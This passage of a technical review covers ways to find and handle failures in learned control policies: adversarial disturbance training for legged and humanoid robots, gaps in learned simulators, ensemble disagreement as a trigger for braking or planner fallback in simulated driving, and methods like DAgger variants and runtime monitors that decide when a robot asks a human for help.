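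The competition policy improved much more after a single round. During retraining, each simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the adversary, which used all three types of disturbance, instead of random disturbances. The chance was small because a policy that constantly faces attacks may become too cautious to walk well.

A newly trained adversary failed to topple the retrained policy in simulation, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The attacks also failed on the real robot, even while an operator was pushing it. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered. Retraining barely affected ordinary walking, changing the average speed error by at most 0.008 m/s on any of four types of ground.

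The robot did better than the patched Go programs, all of which lost to new attacks. One likely reason is that the robot's adversary controls only a few quantities within narrow limits, while a Go player can set up a huge variety of positions. But a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of a weakness, because each training run tends to settle on one strategy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every weakness.

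Changing the adversary's reward exposed other weaknesses in the original policy. Without the terms for tilt, shaking and torque, the adversary made the robot's body hit a front leg. With a large reward for torque, it overloaded a knee motor. On simulated stairs, an adversary that received the height measurements turned the robot and led it to the edge before making it fall. No adversary altered the height measurements, which make up most of what the policy observes.

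The same approach can compare policies. A tester lowers the limit on the adversary's force until the robot stays up, and the lowest limit at which the robot still falls measures its robustness. By this measure, a walker retrained against an adversary did better than one trained only with random pushes, which did better than one trained with neither. The measure can overstate robustness, since a better adversary might need less force.

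Conventional controllers can have similar weaknesses. In simulation, the researchers also toppled a different four-legged robot whose controller plans its steps using a physics model instead of a learned policy.

### Fewer falls on real stairs

The strongest later hardware evidence comes from a humanoid robot. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and maps the ground with a laser scanner. Their adversary can alter the sensor readings, the height map, the policy's actions and the motor strength.

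The adversary also decides at each step whether to attack, and loses some reward for each attack, so it saves its attacks for moments when the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, it did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then made the robot fall with a few disturbances as it reached the stairs. The moments it chooses to attack are therefore likely failure states. Training against an adversary that attacked all the time made the policy overcautious, and it walked worse without disturbances than a policy trained with random ones.

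The researchers trained the adversary and the policy in turn. These are the shares of simulated runs that the robot completed:

| Training | Under random disturbances | Under learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The conference version, *Keep on Going*, reports a spread of 6.4 points either way for the last figure. The middle row matters most for testing, because a policy that survives 94% of random disturbances can look nearly ready to use. The last row is fully reassuring only if the attacks came from a new adversary trained against the finished policy.

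The researchers then had the real robot cross five kinds of terrain, 20 times each, without any artificial attacks:

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 30° slopes | 55% | 90% |
| 16 cm stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Total successes rose from 64 to 90 out of 100. With only 20 trials per terrain, the differences on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance, but the overall difference is too large for that. Many falls happened at thin ridges where two kinds of terrain met, and the robot's height map often missed these ridges.

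This result partly answers the objection that learned attacks are unrealistic. Even if the exact sequences would never occur naturally, training against them prevented ordinary falls. The result doesn't show that the falls found in simulation would recur on the real robot, because the researchers did not replay the attacks on it.

### Falls that a simulator misses

An adversary can only find failures that its simulator can produce. This is a particular problem for learned simulators, in which a network trained on recordings predicts the robot's next state. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt simulators of this kind for a version of ANYmal from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which included a fall. Policies trained in the rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2% of their runs there, but in all 80 runs in a conventional physics simulator. Testing the rebuilt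 simulators on recordings they had not seen before did not reveal the problem, because their predictions were accurate on those recordings.

Adjusting a physics simulator to match data from the real robot can leave the same gap. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a real Digit humanoid that fell when walking backwards. Because it fell, the simulator had no valid recordings of backward walking to match, and the adjusted version never reproduced the fall. Policies retrained in that simulator failed in the same way as the original policy.

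Recent searches for failures in drone policies have mostly been done in simulation. For example, *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) looks for false satellite-navigation signals that lead a fixed reinforcement learning policy off course. It limits the search to signals that the drone's error check would not detect, which is another way to keep disturbances realistic.

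Testers can use a few hardware trials to correct a simulator's predictions. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,000 simulated runs and 30 real ones to search for velocity commands that a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, follows badly. It counted a large average speed error as a failure, whether or not the robot fell.

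The method trains a small network on the real results so far and uses it to predict the error for a few commands near a given one. It then compares the simulated errors for those commands with those for a larger set nearby. If the few commands average 0.4 in simulation and the larger set averages 0.6, the few were probably easier than usual, so the method raises its prediction by β × 0.2. The factor β depends on how closely the simulated errors track the predicted real ones. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the simulated errors don't change the prediction. The method then picks a varied set of commands with high predicted errors for the next real trials.

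About 60% of the new method's real trials were failures, compared with 50% for an earlier method, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Severe failures made up about 20% of the new method's trials, while the earlier method found none. These figures come from only two repetitions.

The simulated robot used a reinforcement learning policy, while the real one used the manufacturer's controller, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy's failures in simulation match its failures on hardware. Some failures also happened because cardboard boxes surrounded the robot. When commanded to move fast, the robot reached a box and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, which counted as failing to follow the command.

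## Disagreement between value estimates in simulated traffic

A search in a simulator can't cover everything a car will meet in traffic, so the car also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar situations. One way is to train several networks for the same job and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This requires no oracle or examples of failure, and the warning can come before the car acts. The methods in this section compare estimates of value or risk, while other researchers compare two complete driving systems or several actions sampled from one policy.

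The reinforcement learning driving policies ran only in simulators, while a related method ran on a real drone and a small real car. A failure is a collision, and one study also counts getting stuck. A failure state is one in which the policy's chosen action is likely to lead to a failure. Disagreement indicates that the networks had little relevant data, so it detects failure states only indirectly and helps only if the dangerous states are also the unfamiliar ones.

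### Why networks agree in familiar states

Suppose several networks with the same structure but different random starting weights each learn to estimate Q-values. If a state came up thousands of times in training, the data has pulled every network's estimate towards the same value. In a state unlike any in the data, each estimate depends on how that network happens to extrapolate.

Bootstrapping increases this effect by giving each network a different random sample of the data. If each experience has a 50% chance of appearing in each of ten networks' samples, an event that happened once will appear in about five of the samples, while one that happened 1,000 times will appear about 500 times in every sample.

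But bootstrapping can't create differences that the data doesn't contain. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. All its networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. Their solution is to add a fixed random network, called a randomised prior, to each trained one:

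Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Here fₖ is the trained part of network k, pₖ is the random part, which never changes, and β sets the weight of the random part. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits the data, so in familiar states fₖ cancels out the differences between the random parts. In unfamiliar states, those differences remain. This example has four networks and β = 1:

| State | Part | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
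|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Fixed | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Familiar | Trained | 7.6 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| Familiar | Q-value | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Unfamiliar | Fixed | −2 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | Trained | 9 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfamiliar | Q-value | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 |

The average Q-value is 10 in both states, but the standard deviation is 0.4 in the familiar state and 3 in the unfamiliar one. Osband and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference for linear models with normally distributed noise, but this guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

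Dropout is an alternative that takes less compute because it needs only one network. It runs the network several times, switching off random parts each time, and compares the outputs. However, Osband and colleagues show that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of the outputs is the same whether the network has seen a set of data once or many times.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compared these techniques on a 12-by-4 grid. The agent always started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half. The researchers then swapped the two halves to create unfamiliar states. Bootstrapped estimates disagreed more in the swapped version throughout training, and randomised priors widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the familiar version. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based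 Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also found that dropout did not give usable results.

Disagreement measures uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, not from chance. Ten networks trained on a million tosses of a fair coin should all put the probability of heads at about 50%, although none can predict the next toss. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) estimates both kinds of uncertainty, so a car at a junction with a blocked view can allow for hidden traffic and for gaps in its training.

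### From disagreement to braking

Two studies from 2020 apply randomised priors to driving, one on a motorway and one at intersections. Both use ten Q-networks and measure disagreement about an action by dividing the standard deviation of its Q-values by their mean. At each step, the car chooses its action as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and the ratio for every possible action.
2. Rule out actions whose ratio is above the threshold.
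3. Take the remaining action with the highest mean.
4. If no actions remain, brake hard.

The threshold in the intersection study is 0.2. In the example above, the familiar state gives 0.4/10 = 0.04, so the action is allowed. The unfamiliar state gives 3/10 = 0.3, so the action is ruled out. If every other action is also above 0.2, the car brakes.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean has drawbacks. If the car received an extra point at every step, the mean would rise and the standard deviation would stay the same, so the ratio would fall even though the estimates would be no more reliable. A threshold from one task therefore can't be reused in another. The ratio also becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. A negative mean gives a negative ratio, so the rule, taken literally, could reject a good but uncertain action and accept one that is predicted to end in a crash. *Safe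 Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) avoids these problems by using the variance of the Q-values instead, but its threshold depends on the scale of the rewards.

### A lorry on a motorway

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained a policy to drive a 16-metre lorry on a simulated three-lane one-way motorway. The other vehicles had desired speeds of 15 to 35 m/s. The lorry earned up to one point per step for driving fast and lost ten points for colliding, driving too close to another vehicle or making another driver brake sharply. During training, one of the ten networks, chosen at random for each run, controlled the lorry.

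In ordinary traffic, the ratio for the chosen action settled at about 0.01, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.02. When they added oncoming vehicles, which the policy had never encountered, the ratio always exceeded 0.2, more than ten times the threshold.

They also compared the ensemble with a standard deep Q-network agent, which has a single network and no measure of uncertainty, in two unfamiliar situations. In the first, a vehicle had stopped 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The standard agent braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's average Q-value was also highest for keeping the same speed, which would have caused a crash. But as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the ratio rose above the threshold and the lorry braked hard. Stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes about 78 metres, so it had plenty of room.

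In the second situation, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the lorry's target lane. The standard agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble's ratio was above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for staying in lane and braking gently, so the lorry waited until the car had passed. The margin was small, and a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change. Each situation is a single example, so the results don't give a collision rate.

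### Cars at an intersection

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, measured collisions over many runs. The tested car approached a simulated intersection at 10 m/s and could go first, give way or follow one of up to four other cars. In training, those cars had desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s, and three quarters of them drove through without reacting to the tested car. The tested car earned one point for crossing safely and lost one for colliding.

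In ordinary test runs, the ratio for the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and was below 0.15 in 99% of cases, which is why the researchers chose a threshold of 0.2. The fallback was to give way, braking at up to 10 m/s², twice the usual limit. These are the results of both studies:

| Situation | Standard agent | Ensemble without the rule | Ensemble with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, ordinary traffic | Occasional collisions | No collisions | Not tested |
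| Motorway, stopped vehicle | Collision | Would have collided | Braked in time |
| Motorway, speeding car behind | Collision | Would have collided | Waited for it to pass |
| Intersection, ordinary traffic | More collisions than the ensemble | Occasional collisions | No collisions |
| Intersection, other cars at up to 20 m/s | Collisions | Collisions | Most collisions avoided |

Some collisions at the intersection happened in ordinary traffic, the same kind the policy had trained on. In one, the car braked too late to avoid a crash. The ratio had risen sharply while the car was still making the wrong choices, and with the rule it braked early enough. Hoel and colleagues explain that rare events contribute so little to training that the trained parts of the networks don't adapt to the random parts. Disagreement can therefore reveal gaps within the range of the training data as well as outside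 it.

Having no collisions in 100 test runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also used ordinary test runs to choose the threshold, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new runs.

The rule intervened more often as the other cars' speed increased. In one run, a car approached at 20 m/s, and both the ensemble agent and the standard agent estimated that they could cross first. Just before the ensemble agent reached the last point at which it could stop, its ratio exceeded the threshold for every action, so it gave way.

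The rule depends on a fallback that is safe in unfamiliar situations. Braking hard works before a crossing but may be dangerous in the middle of one, or on a motorway with a lorry close behind. According to both studies, a real vehicle would probably need a separate safety system as well. The method also takes more computing. On the motorway, training took 72 hours for the ensemble and 36 for the standard agent.

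### Slowing real robots

A robot can also respond to disagreement gradually. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to learn about obstacles without high-speed crashes. Their robots used a planner, rather than a separate policy network, to choose among a fixed set of movements. Several networks predicted from a camera image whether a planned movement would end in a collision, and the robots retrained these networks on their own experience as they went.

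Each network outputs a score, which the logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns into a probability. If μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, the planner uses

P = L(μ + λσ)

where λ sets how cautious the robot is. The penalty for a movement is proportional to P times the square of the speed.

Suppose the average score is −3. If the networks agree exactly, P is 4.7%. If σ is 2 and λ is 1, P rises to L(−1), or 26.9%, and the robot would have to slow to about 42% of its original speed to bring the penalty back to its earlier value. If the networks agree that the way is clear, the robot has no such incentive to slow down.

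The researchers tested the method on a Parrot Bebop 2 drone that had to fly around a single obstacle. It began with six recorded flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. A pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. The drone had far fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 m/s.

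The results for a one-tenth-scale car with a target speed of 1.2 m/s were weaker. It had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, but the researchers ran each version only twice, so the difference may be due to chance. By the end of training, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs.

A robot that is slower everywhere will have fewer fast crashes, so Kahn and colleagues tested whether disagreement itself helped. In a drone simulator, they replaced the disagreement term λσ with a constant. Small constants made the drone no safer, and a large one made it safer but much slower. Disagreement gave a better balance of safety and speed, so it must have carried some information about where the danger was.

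### Falling back on an ordinary planner

When its learned policy is uncertain, a car can hand control to a conventional planner instead of braking. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, call this uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a left turn across traffic at a T-junction without traffic lights. The baseline is a rule-based planner that predicts how other vehicles will move and chooses the best of seven paths that appear free of collisions.

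Ten Q-networks estimate the value of the learned action and of the planner's action. The car takes the learned action only if all of these are true:

- The average Q-value of the learned action is at least as high as that of the planner's action.
- A large enough share of the networks rate the learned action higher.
- Training has included both actions in similar states at least a set number of times.

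The networks vote on which action is better, so they can disagree about the exact values and still vote the same way. If one network estimates 0.6 for the learned action and 0.5 for the planner's, and another estimates 0.9 and 0.8, both vote for the learned action. Hoel and colleagues' method would count the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 as uncertainty, even though it doesn't affect the choice.

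The researchers tested versions of the policy from different stages of training, each on 1,000 attempts at the turn. The combined system's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% during training and was higher than the planner's at every stage. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps.

The paper says this guarantees that the system will outperform the baseline, but the evidence is an experiment on one junction. The comparison relies on the networks' estimates, so the planner will not take over if those estimates are all too high for a bad action.

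Disagreement alone was also a weak signal. In three example states, the variance between networks was 0.005 after 431 training updates, 0.013 after 38 and 0.017 after none. The car did better when the system also counted training updates. To count them by state, the researchers divided the range of every input into ten parts, which gives 10²⁰ possible combinations for 20 inputs. This method would be hard to use with camera images, because almost every state would be new.

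### When the networks share a mistake

If Q is the true value and μ is the networks' average estimate, the networks' average squared error is their variance plus (μ − Q)². Disagreement measures only the variance. If ten networks all estimate 10 when the true value is −5, their disagreement is zero and their average squared error is 225. Networks can share a mistake like this because their input lacks a feature, such as the ambulance's siren, or because they don't use information they receive.

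The strongest evidence of this comes from Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*. They studied world models for a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed image network turns each camera frame into features, and three separately trained predictors estimate the next frame's features. The predictors learned from recordings without rewards, so this is not a direct test of Q-networks. Khan and Šiljak used the simulator to measure the distance between the block's predicted and true positions.

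When the pusher made movements unlike those in training, the position error after ten predicted steps was 2.6 times as high as usual, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as high. The researchers then changed the physics during a run. They compared disagreement with "surprise", which is the difference between the predicted features and those of the frame that actually arrived. These are the changes relative to the same run without the disturbance:

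| Change | Position error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

With alarms set to go off in 5% of undisturbed runs, surprise detected 85% of the shoves and disagreement detected 6%. These rates were measured at the moment of the shove, before the displaced block had appeared in the predictors' input, which put disagreement at a disadvantage. But two steps later, when the block was visible in its new position, disagreement was below normal and flagged only 3% of runs. On the slippery floor it flagged 2%, so in both cases the alarm went off less often than in undisturbed runs. Changing the lighting, which had no physical effect, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of these physical changes did.

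Khan and Šiljak distinguish unfamiliar inputs from unfamiliar consequences. Disagreement can rise when an input looks new, but a slippery floor changes the consequences of an action even when the input looks ordinary. The unfamiliar traffic in Hoel and colleagues' studies always produced unfamiliar inputs, because the networks received the other vehicles' positions and speeds directly. On an icy road, those numbers could be the same as in training, and the networks might agree on a braking distance that was far too short.

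### Shared features, shared data and the time step

The three predictors used the same image features and were trained on the same recordings, in which friction never varied, so training did not push them to learn different rules for a slippery floor. The features contained some evidence of the change, since a simple classifier could use them to distinguish slippery-floor frames from ordinary ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.77, but the predictors did not use this evidence.

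To find out why, the researchers replaced the two earlier frames in the input with copies of the current one, which removed all motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%, although the block was sliding. Using earlier frames from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier frames but not the block's motion between them. In training, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the current frame and the next action were almost enough to predict what happened next.

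The time step can also make disagreement look more informative than it is. Errors and disagreement both grow as a model predicts further ahead, so they are correlated even if disagreement can't identify which runs are going wrong. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, counting the steps ranked errors as well as disagreement did. A fair test compares predictions at the same step. When the model predicted one step ahead in familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56, which is useful, but by 15 steps it had fallen to 0.22.

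An evaluation that compares the end of one run with the beginning of another may measure only the passing of time. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also deals with this problem, by comparing step 300 of a disturbed run with step 300 of an undisturbed one.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested a type of world model used in Dreamer, a well-known reinforcement learning method, on four simulated control tasks. Disagreement was high when a predicted run started from an unfamiliar state, but soon fell to normal levels while the error kept growing. The predictions had drifted back towards familiar states, regardless of what would really have happened. The model also predicted more reward than the agent would have received. A model that used joint positions and speeds instead of images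 became unstable in unfamiliar states and its disagreement stayed high, so disagreement was a more useful warning for that model.

Khan and Šiljak did not find this drift in their model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps but ranked the errors poorly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) also suggests that the signal is best close to the training data, where disagreement ranked errors well. It ranked them worse further away, and adding a score meant to account for distance from the data made the ranking worse on new kinds of test.

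### Possible remedies

One remedy is to use surprise as well as disagreement. *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates a world model's errors from real observations as the robot runs, then adjusts its estimate of how safe the current state is. This can detect a slippery floor even when the networks agree. But surprise can be measured only after the robot has acted, so it can't prevent a crash caused by a single wrong action. Disagreement can appear earlier, which is a reason to use both.

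Another option is to make the networks more varied, such as by using randomised priors or different image networks. Khan and Šiljak didn't test this, but they doubt that it would be enough, because if none of the networks uses the block's motion, their value estimates have no basis for differing over friction. Their ensemble had only three members, each with about 5% of the training steps of the published model, and they tested it on one simulated task. However, the published model also failed to use the block's motion, so the short training does not explain the ensemble's failure to do so.

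Training with several levels of friction would probably fix this failure, but the same problem could recur with any other property that stayed constant in training, such as the block's weight. A more general solution is a network that estimates such properties from recent experience. Researchers have built walking robots that infer friction and load from about half a second of movement. Khan and Šiljak suggest testing whether a predictor of this kind would disagree in the right places. Until then, they recommend checking whether a model's inputs would reveal a change before relying on its disagreement to detect one.

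## Asking a person only when the policy is likely to err

When the networks in the simulated cars disagreed, the cars braked or handed control to a conventional planner. A robot can also ask a person what to do, but a person can't answer all the time. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) lists the burden of labelling every state as one of two main drawbacks of existing ways to teach robots by imitation. If a robot arm chooses an action ten times a second, labelling every state would take about 10,000 labels for 17 minutes of work.

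The methods in this section try to identify the few states where a person's answer matters. Most of the policies were learned by imitation, though two of the studies use reinforcement learning. Some methods treat a state as a failure state if the policy's action differs too much from an expert's. Others do so if the run is likely to fail from that state.

### From labelling every state to labelling some

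The starting point is DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). A policy trained on demonstrations performs the task, sharing control with the expert at random, while the expert labels every state visited with the right action. The policy then trains on all the labels collected so far and tries again, so it learns what to do in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

This works well if the expert is a program, but a person finds it difficult even before getting tired. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches back and forth at random, the driver feels a lag in the steering and starts to steer differently, so the labels no longer show how the person would normally drive.

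In 2016, Zhang and Cho proposed SafeDAgger, which asks for fewer labels. A second network learns to predict whether the driving policy's action is close to the expert's. If π(o) is the policy's action for observation o and π*(s) is the expert's action in the real state s, the state counts as unsafe when

‖π(o) − π*(s)‖² > τ

where τ is a fixed limit. Once trained, the second network makes this prediction without seeing the expert's action. The expert takes over only in the states it flags, and only those states become new training data. The share of queries saved is therefore the share of states that the network calls safe, which grows as the policy improves.

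In the racing simulator TORCS, Zhang and Cho found that SafeDAgger needed fewer queries than DAgger and learned faster. Their expert was a program with access to the exact state of the car, so the test doesn't show how much fewer queries would help a human expert. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, point out that updating the second network requires an expert who can answer at any time, which suits a program better than a person.

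### Letting the driver decide

In HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, a human driver watches the policy drive and decides when to intervene. The driver takes the wheel when the car seems to be in danger, steers it back to safety and returns control. Only these recoveries become new training data. The driver has full control throughout each recovery, so no lag distorts the steering.

The researchers also use the takeovers to set a risk threshold. The policy consists of several networks, and its "doubt" measures how much they disagree. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of their steering and speed commands, the doubt is √(v₁² + v₂²). The threshold is the average doubt at the final 25% of takeovers. The researchers ignore the earlier ones because the policy was weaker then.

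In the test, a car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The policy received the car's position, heading, speed and distances from obstacles, but no camera images. Training started with 10,000 recorded actions, and each of five rounds added at most 2,000 more.

Kelly and colleagues first checked the threshold in simulation, using starts close to obstacles. The finished policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from starts with doubt below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 from starts above it. They expected this difference because good drivers avoid dangerous states, so those states tend to be unfamiliar.

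They then used a real car on a test area with simulated obstacles, which the human driver could see. A second person sat in the car as a safety driver. These are the results over roughly a kilometre per policy:

| Training | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

A policy with a true rate of up to about three collisions per kilometre could plausibly drive one kilometre without any, so the test can't show that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues also say there was too little driving for firm conclusions.

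They also compared the threshold with maps of 40 random obstacle layouts and found it was close to the best possible value for separating free space from obstacles. In one layout they show, tripling the threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and cutting it to a third marked safe areas as dangerous.

The car never used the threshold to request a takeover, which the researchers left to future work. Training also requires someone who watches constantly and reacts fast, and late takeovers could make the threshold too high.

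### A threshold that adapts to the operator

With FIRE, the robot stops and asks. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and its output is higher for actions that look like the expert's. If the output stays below 0.5 for β steps in a row, the robot stops and the operator says whether it was going to fail. The answer adjusts β:

- If the operator agrees, they move the arm to a state from which the policy can finish the task, and β stays the same.
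- If the operator disagrees, the robot carries on and β goes up by 1, so it asks less often.
- If the operator has to stop the robot because it didn't ask, β goes down by 3.

β therefore settles where there are about three false alarms for every missed failure. An operator who minds interruptions more can choose a different ratio. This is easier than estimating the probability of a mistake, as the simple cost rule for queries requires, but it fixes only the balance between the two kinds of error. A poor predictor will still make many of both.

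Ablett and colleagues tested FIRE with a human operator and a simulated robot arm. The tasks were to push a block, put a cylinder on a coaster, and pick up a long block at any angle and put it on a plate. The policies, trained by imitation, reached success rates above 80% within 50 minutes of running time. Policies trained on the same number of expert actions from ordinary demonstrations did much worse.

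The failure predictions were less impressive. The researchers ran the policies to the end 200 times at several stages of training and compared how well the discriminator and the disagreement between ten networks predicted failure. The discriminator usually did better than chance, but neither method was consistently better than the other, and more training data did not reliably help. Raising an alarm whenever either method predicted failure was a reasonable compromise.

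Many of the alarms would also come late. The predictions were right more often than not only when β was at least 30, 35 and 50 steps in the three tasks, which last at most 70, 70 and 80 steps. At that setting, the robot in the last task could not ask until 5 seconds into a run of at most 8 seconds. The operator still has to watch for failures that the system misses, at least during training.

*ASkDAgger* also uses the teacher's feedback to adjust its threshold, aiming for a chosen recall, false alarm rate or minimum success rate. The robot shows the teacher what it plans to do, and a good plan becomes a training example without the teacher having to demonstrate anything.

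### Separating novelty from risk

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue that neither unfamiliarity nor a difference between the robot's action and the expert's is enough to identify the states where the robot needs help. A large difference may be harmless while a gripper crosses empty space, but a tiny one can ruin a grasp. Grasping also remains difficult even after the robot has seen it hundreds of times.

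Their method therefore uses two scores. Novelty is the variance between the actions of several networks, averaged over the parts of the action. Risk is

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal, discounted by a factor γ for every step it takes. The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold. The person keeps control until the policy's action is close to their own and the risk has fallen below the median for past states. This stricter test for handing back control prevents the robot from asking again a moment later.

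The user chooses a query budget instead of the thresholds. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the value that 1% of past states exceeded. In a simulated test, the robot asked because of novelty at 1.15% of steps and because of risk at 0.79%. This is convenient, but the budget does not reflect how often the policy fails. With the same setting, a policy that fails in half its runs would ask about as often as one that fails in one run in 1,000.

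The simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. LazyDAgger in the table below is a version of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers. The middle columns give averages for successful training runs, and the last two show how the finished policies performed without and with a person to help:

| Method | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Success alone | Success with help |
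|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

Removing either score reduced the success rate to 49%. But ThriftyDAgger also collected about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

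Hoque and colleagues repeated the comparison with HG-DAgger on a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs using camera images. The policy trained only on demonstrations never succeeded. Without help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a person could help, both succeeded every time.

### Using takeovers as failure labels

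ThriftyDAgger needs runs in which the policy fails to learn its risk score, and such failures can be dangerous. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, use the moments just before a person takes over as examples of failure instead. Their monitor for robot arms works as follows:

1. A network compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a short list of numbers.
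2. A second network and the policy together simulate 200 possible futures, ten steps ahead.
3. If the predicted states are too far from anything in the demonstrations, the robot calls the person.
4. Otherwise, a classifier trained on past takeovers estimates whether the futures lead to failure. The robot calls if this happens at five of the last ten steps.

The person then watches and decides whether to take over, and these decisions provide labels for the next round of training. The first of the three rounds has no useful labels yet, so a person has to watch all of it.

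The researchers compared the monitor with ThriftyDAgger on a Franka arm in two simulated tasks and two real ones, using policies trained by imitation and keeping the number of takeovers similar. The table shows success rates with human help in the third round and how well each method matched the judgement of a person who watched every step. "Overlap" is the number of steps that both the person and the method flagged, as a share of the steps that at least one of them flagged.

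| Task | Success, ThriftyDAgger | Success, new monitor | Overlap, ThriftyDAgger | Overlap, new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 88.1% | 100% | 15.3% | 27.9% |
| Threading (simulated) | 77.5% | 98.7% | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 57.5% | 92.5% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 70.0% | 82.9% | 19.7% | 25.5% |

The gain on the coffee pods is large, and it was measured on a real robot. The overlap between the steps flagged by the monitor and by the person is still low, at 27.9%. If both flag equally many steps, the monitor catches only 44% of the steps that the person flagged. Yet the policy succeeded in every nut assembly run, so a monitor can call for help in time without matching a person step by step.

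In this comparison, ThriftyDAgger gave false alarms when the arm was grasping or releasing something, because the demonstrations contained several good ways to do it and its networks disagreed. Its risk score also tended to fall as the task progressed, so a fixed threshold gave false alarms at the start and missed failures near the end.

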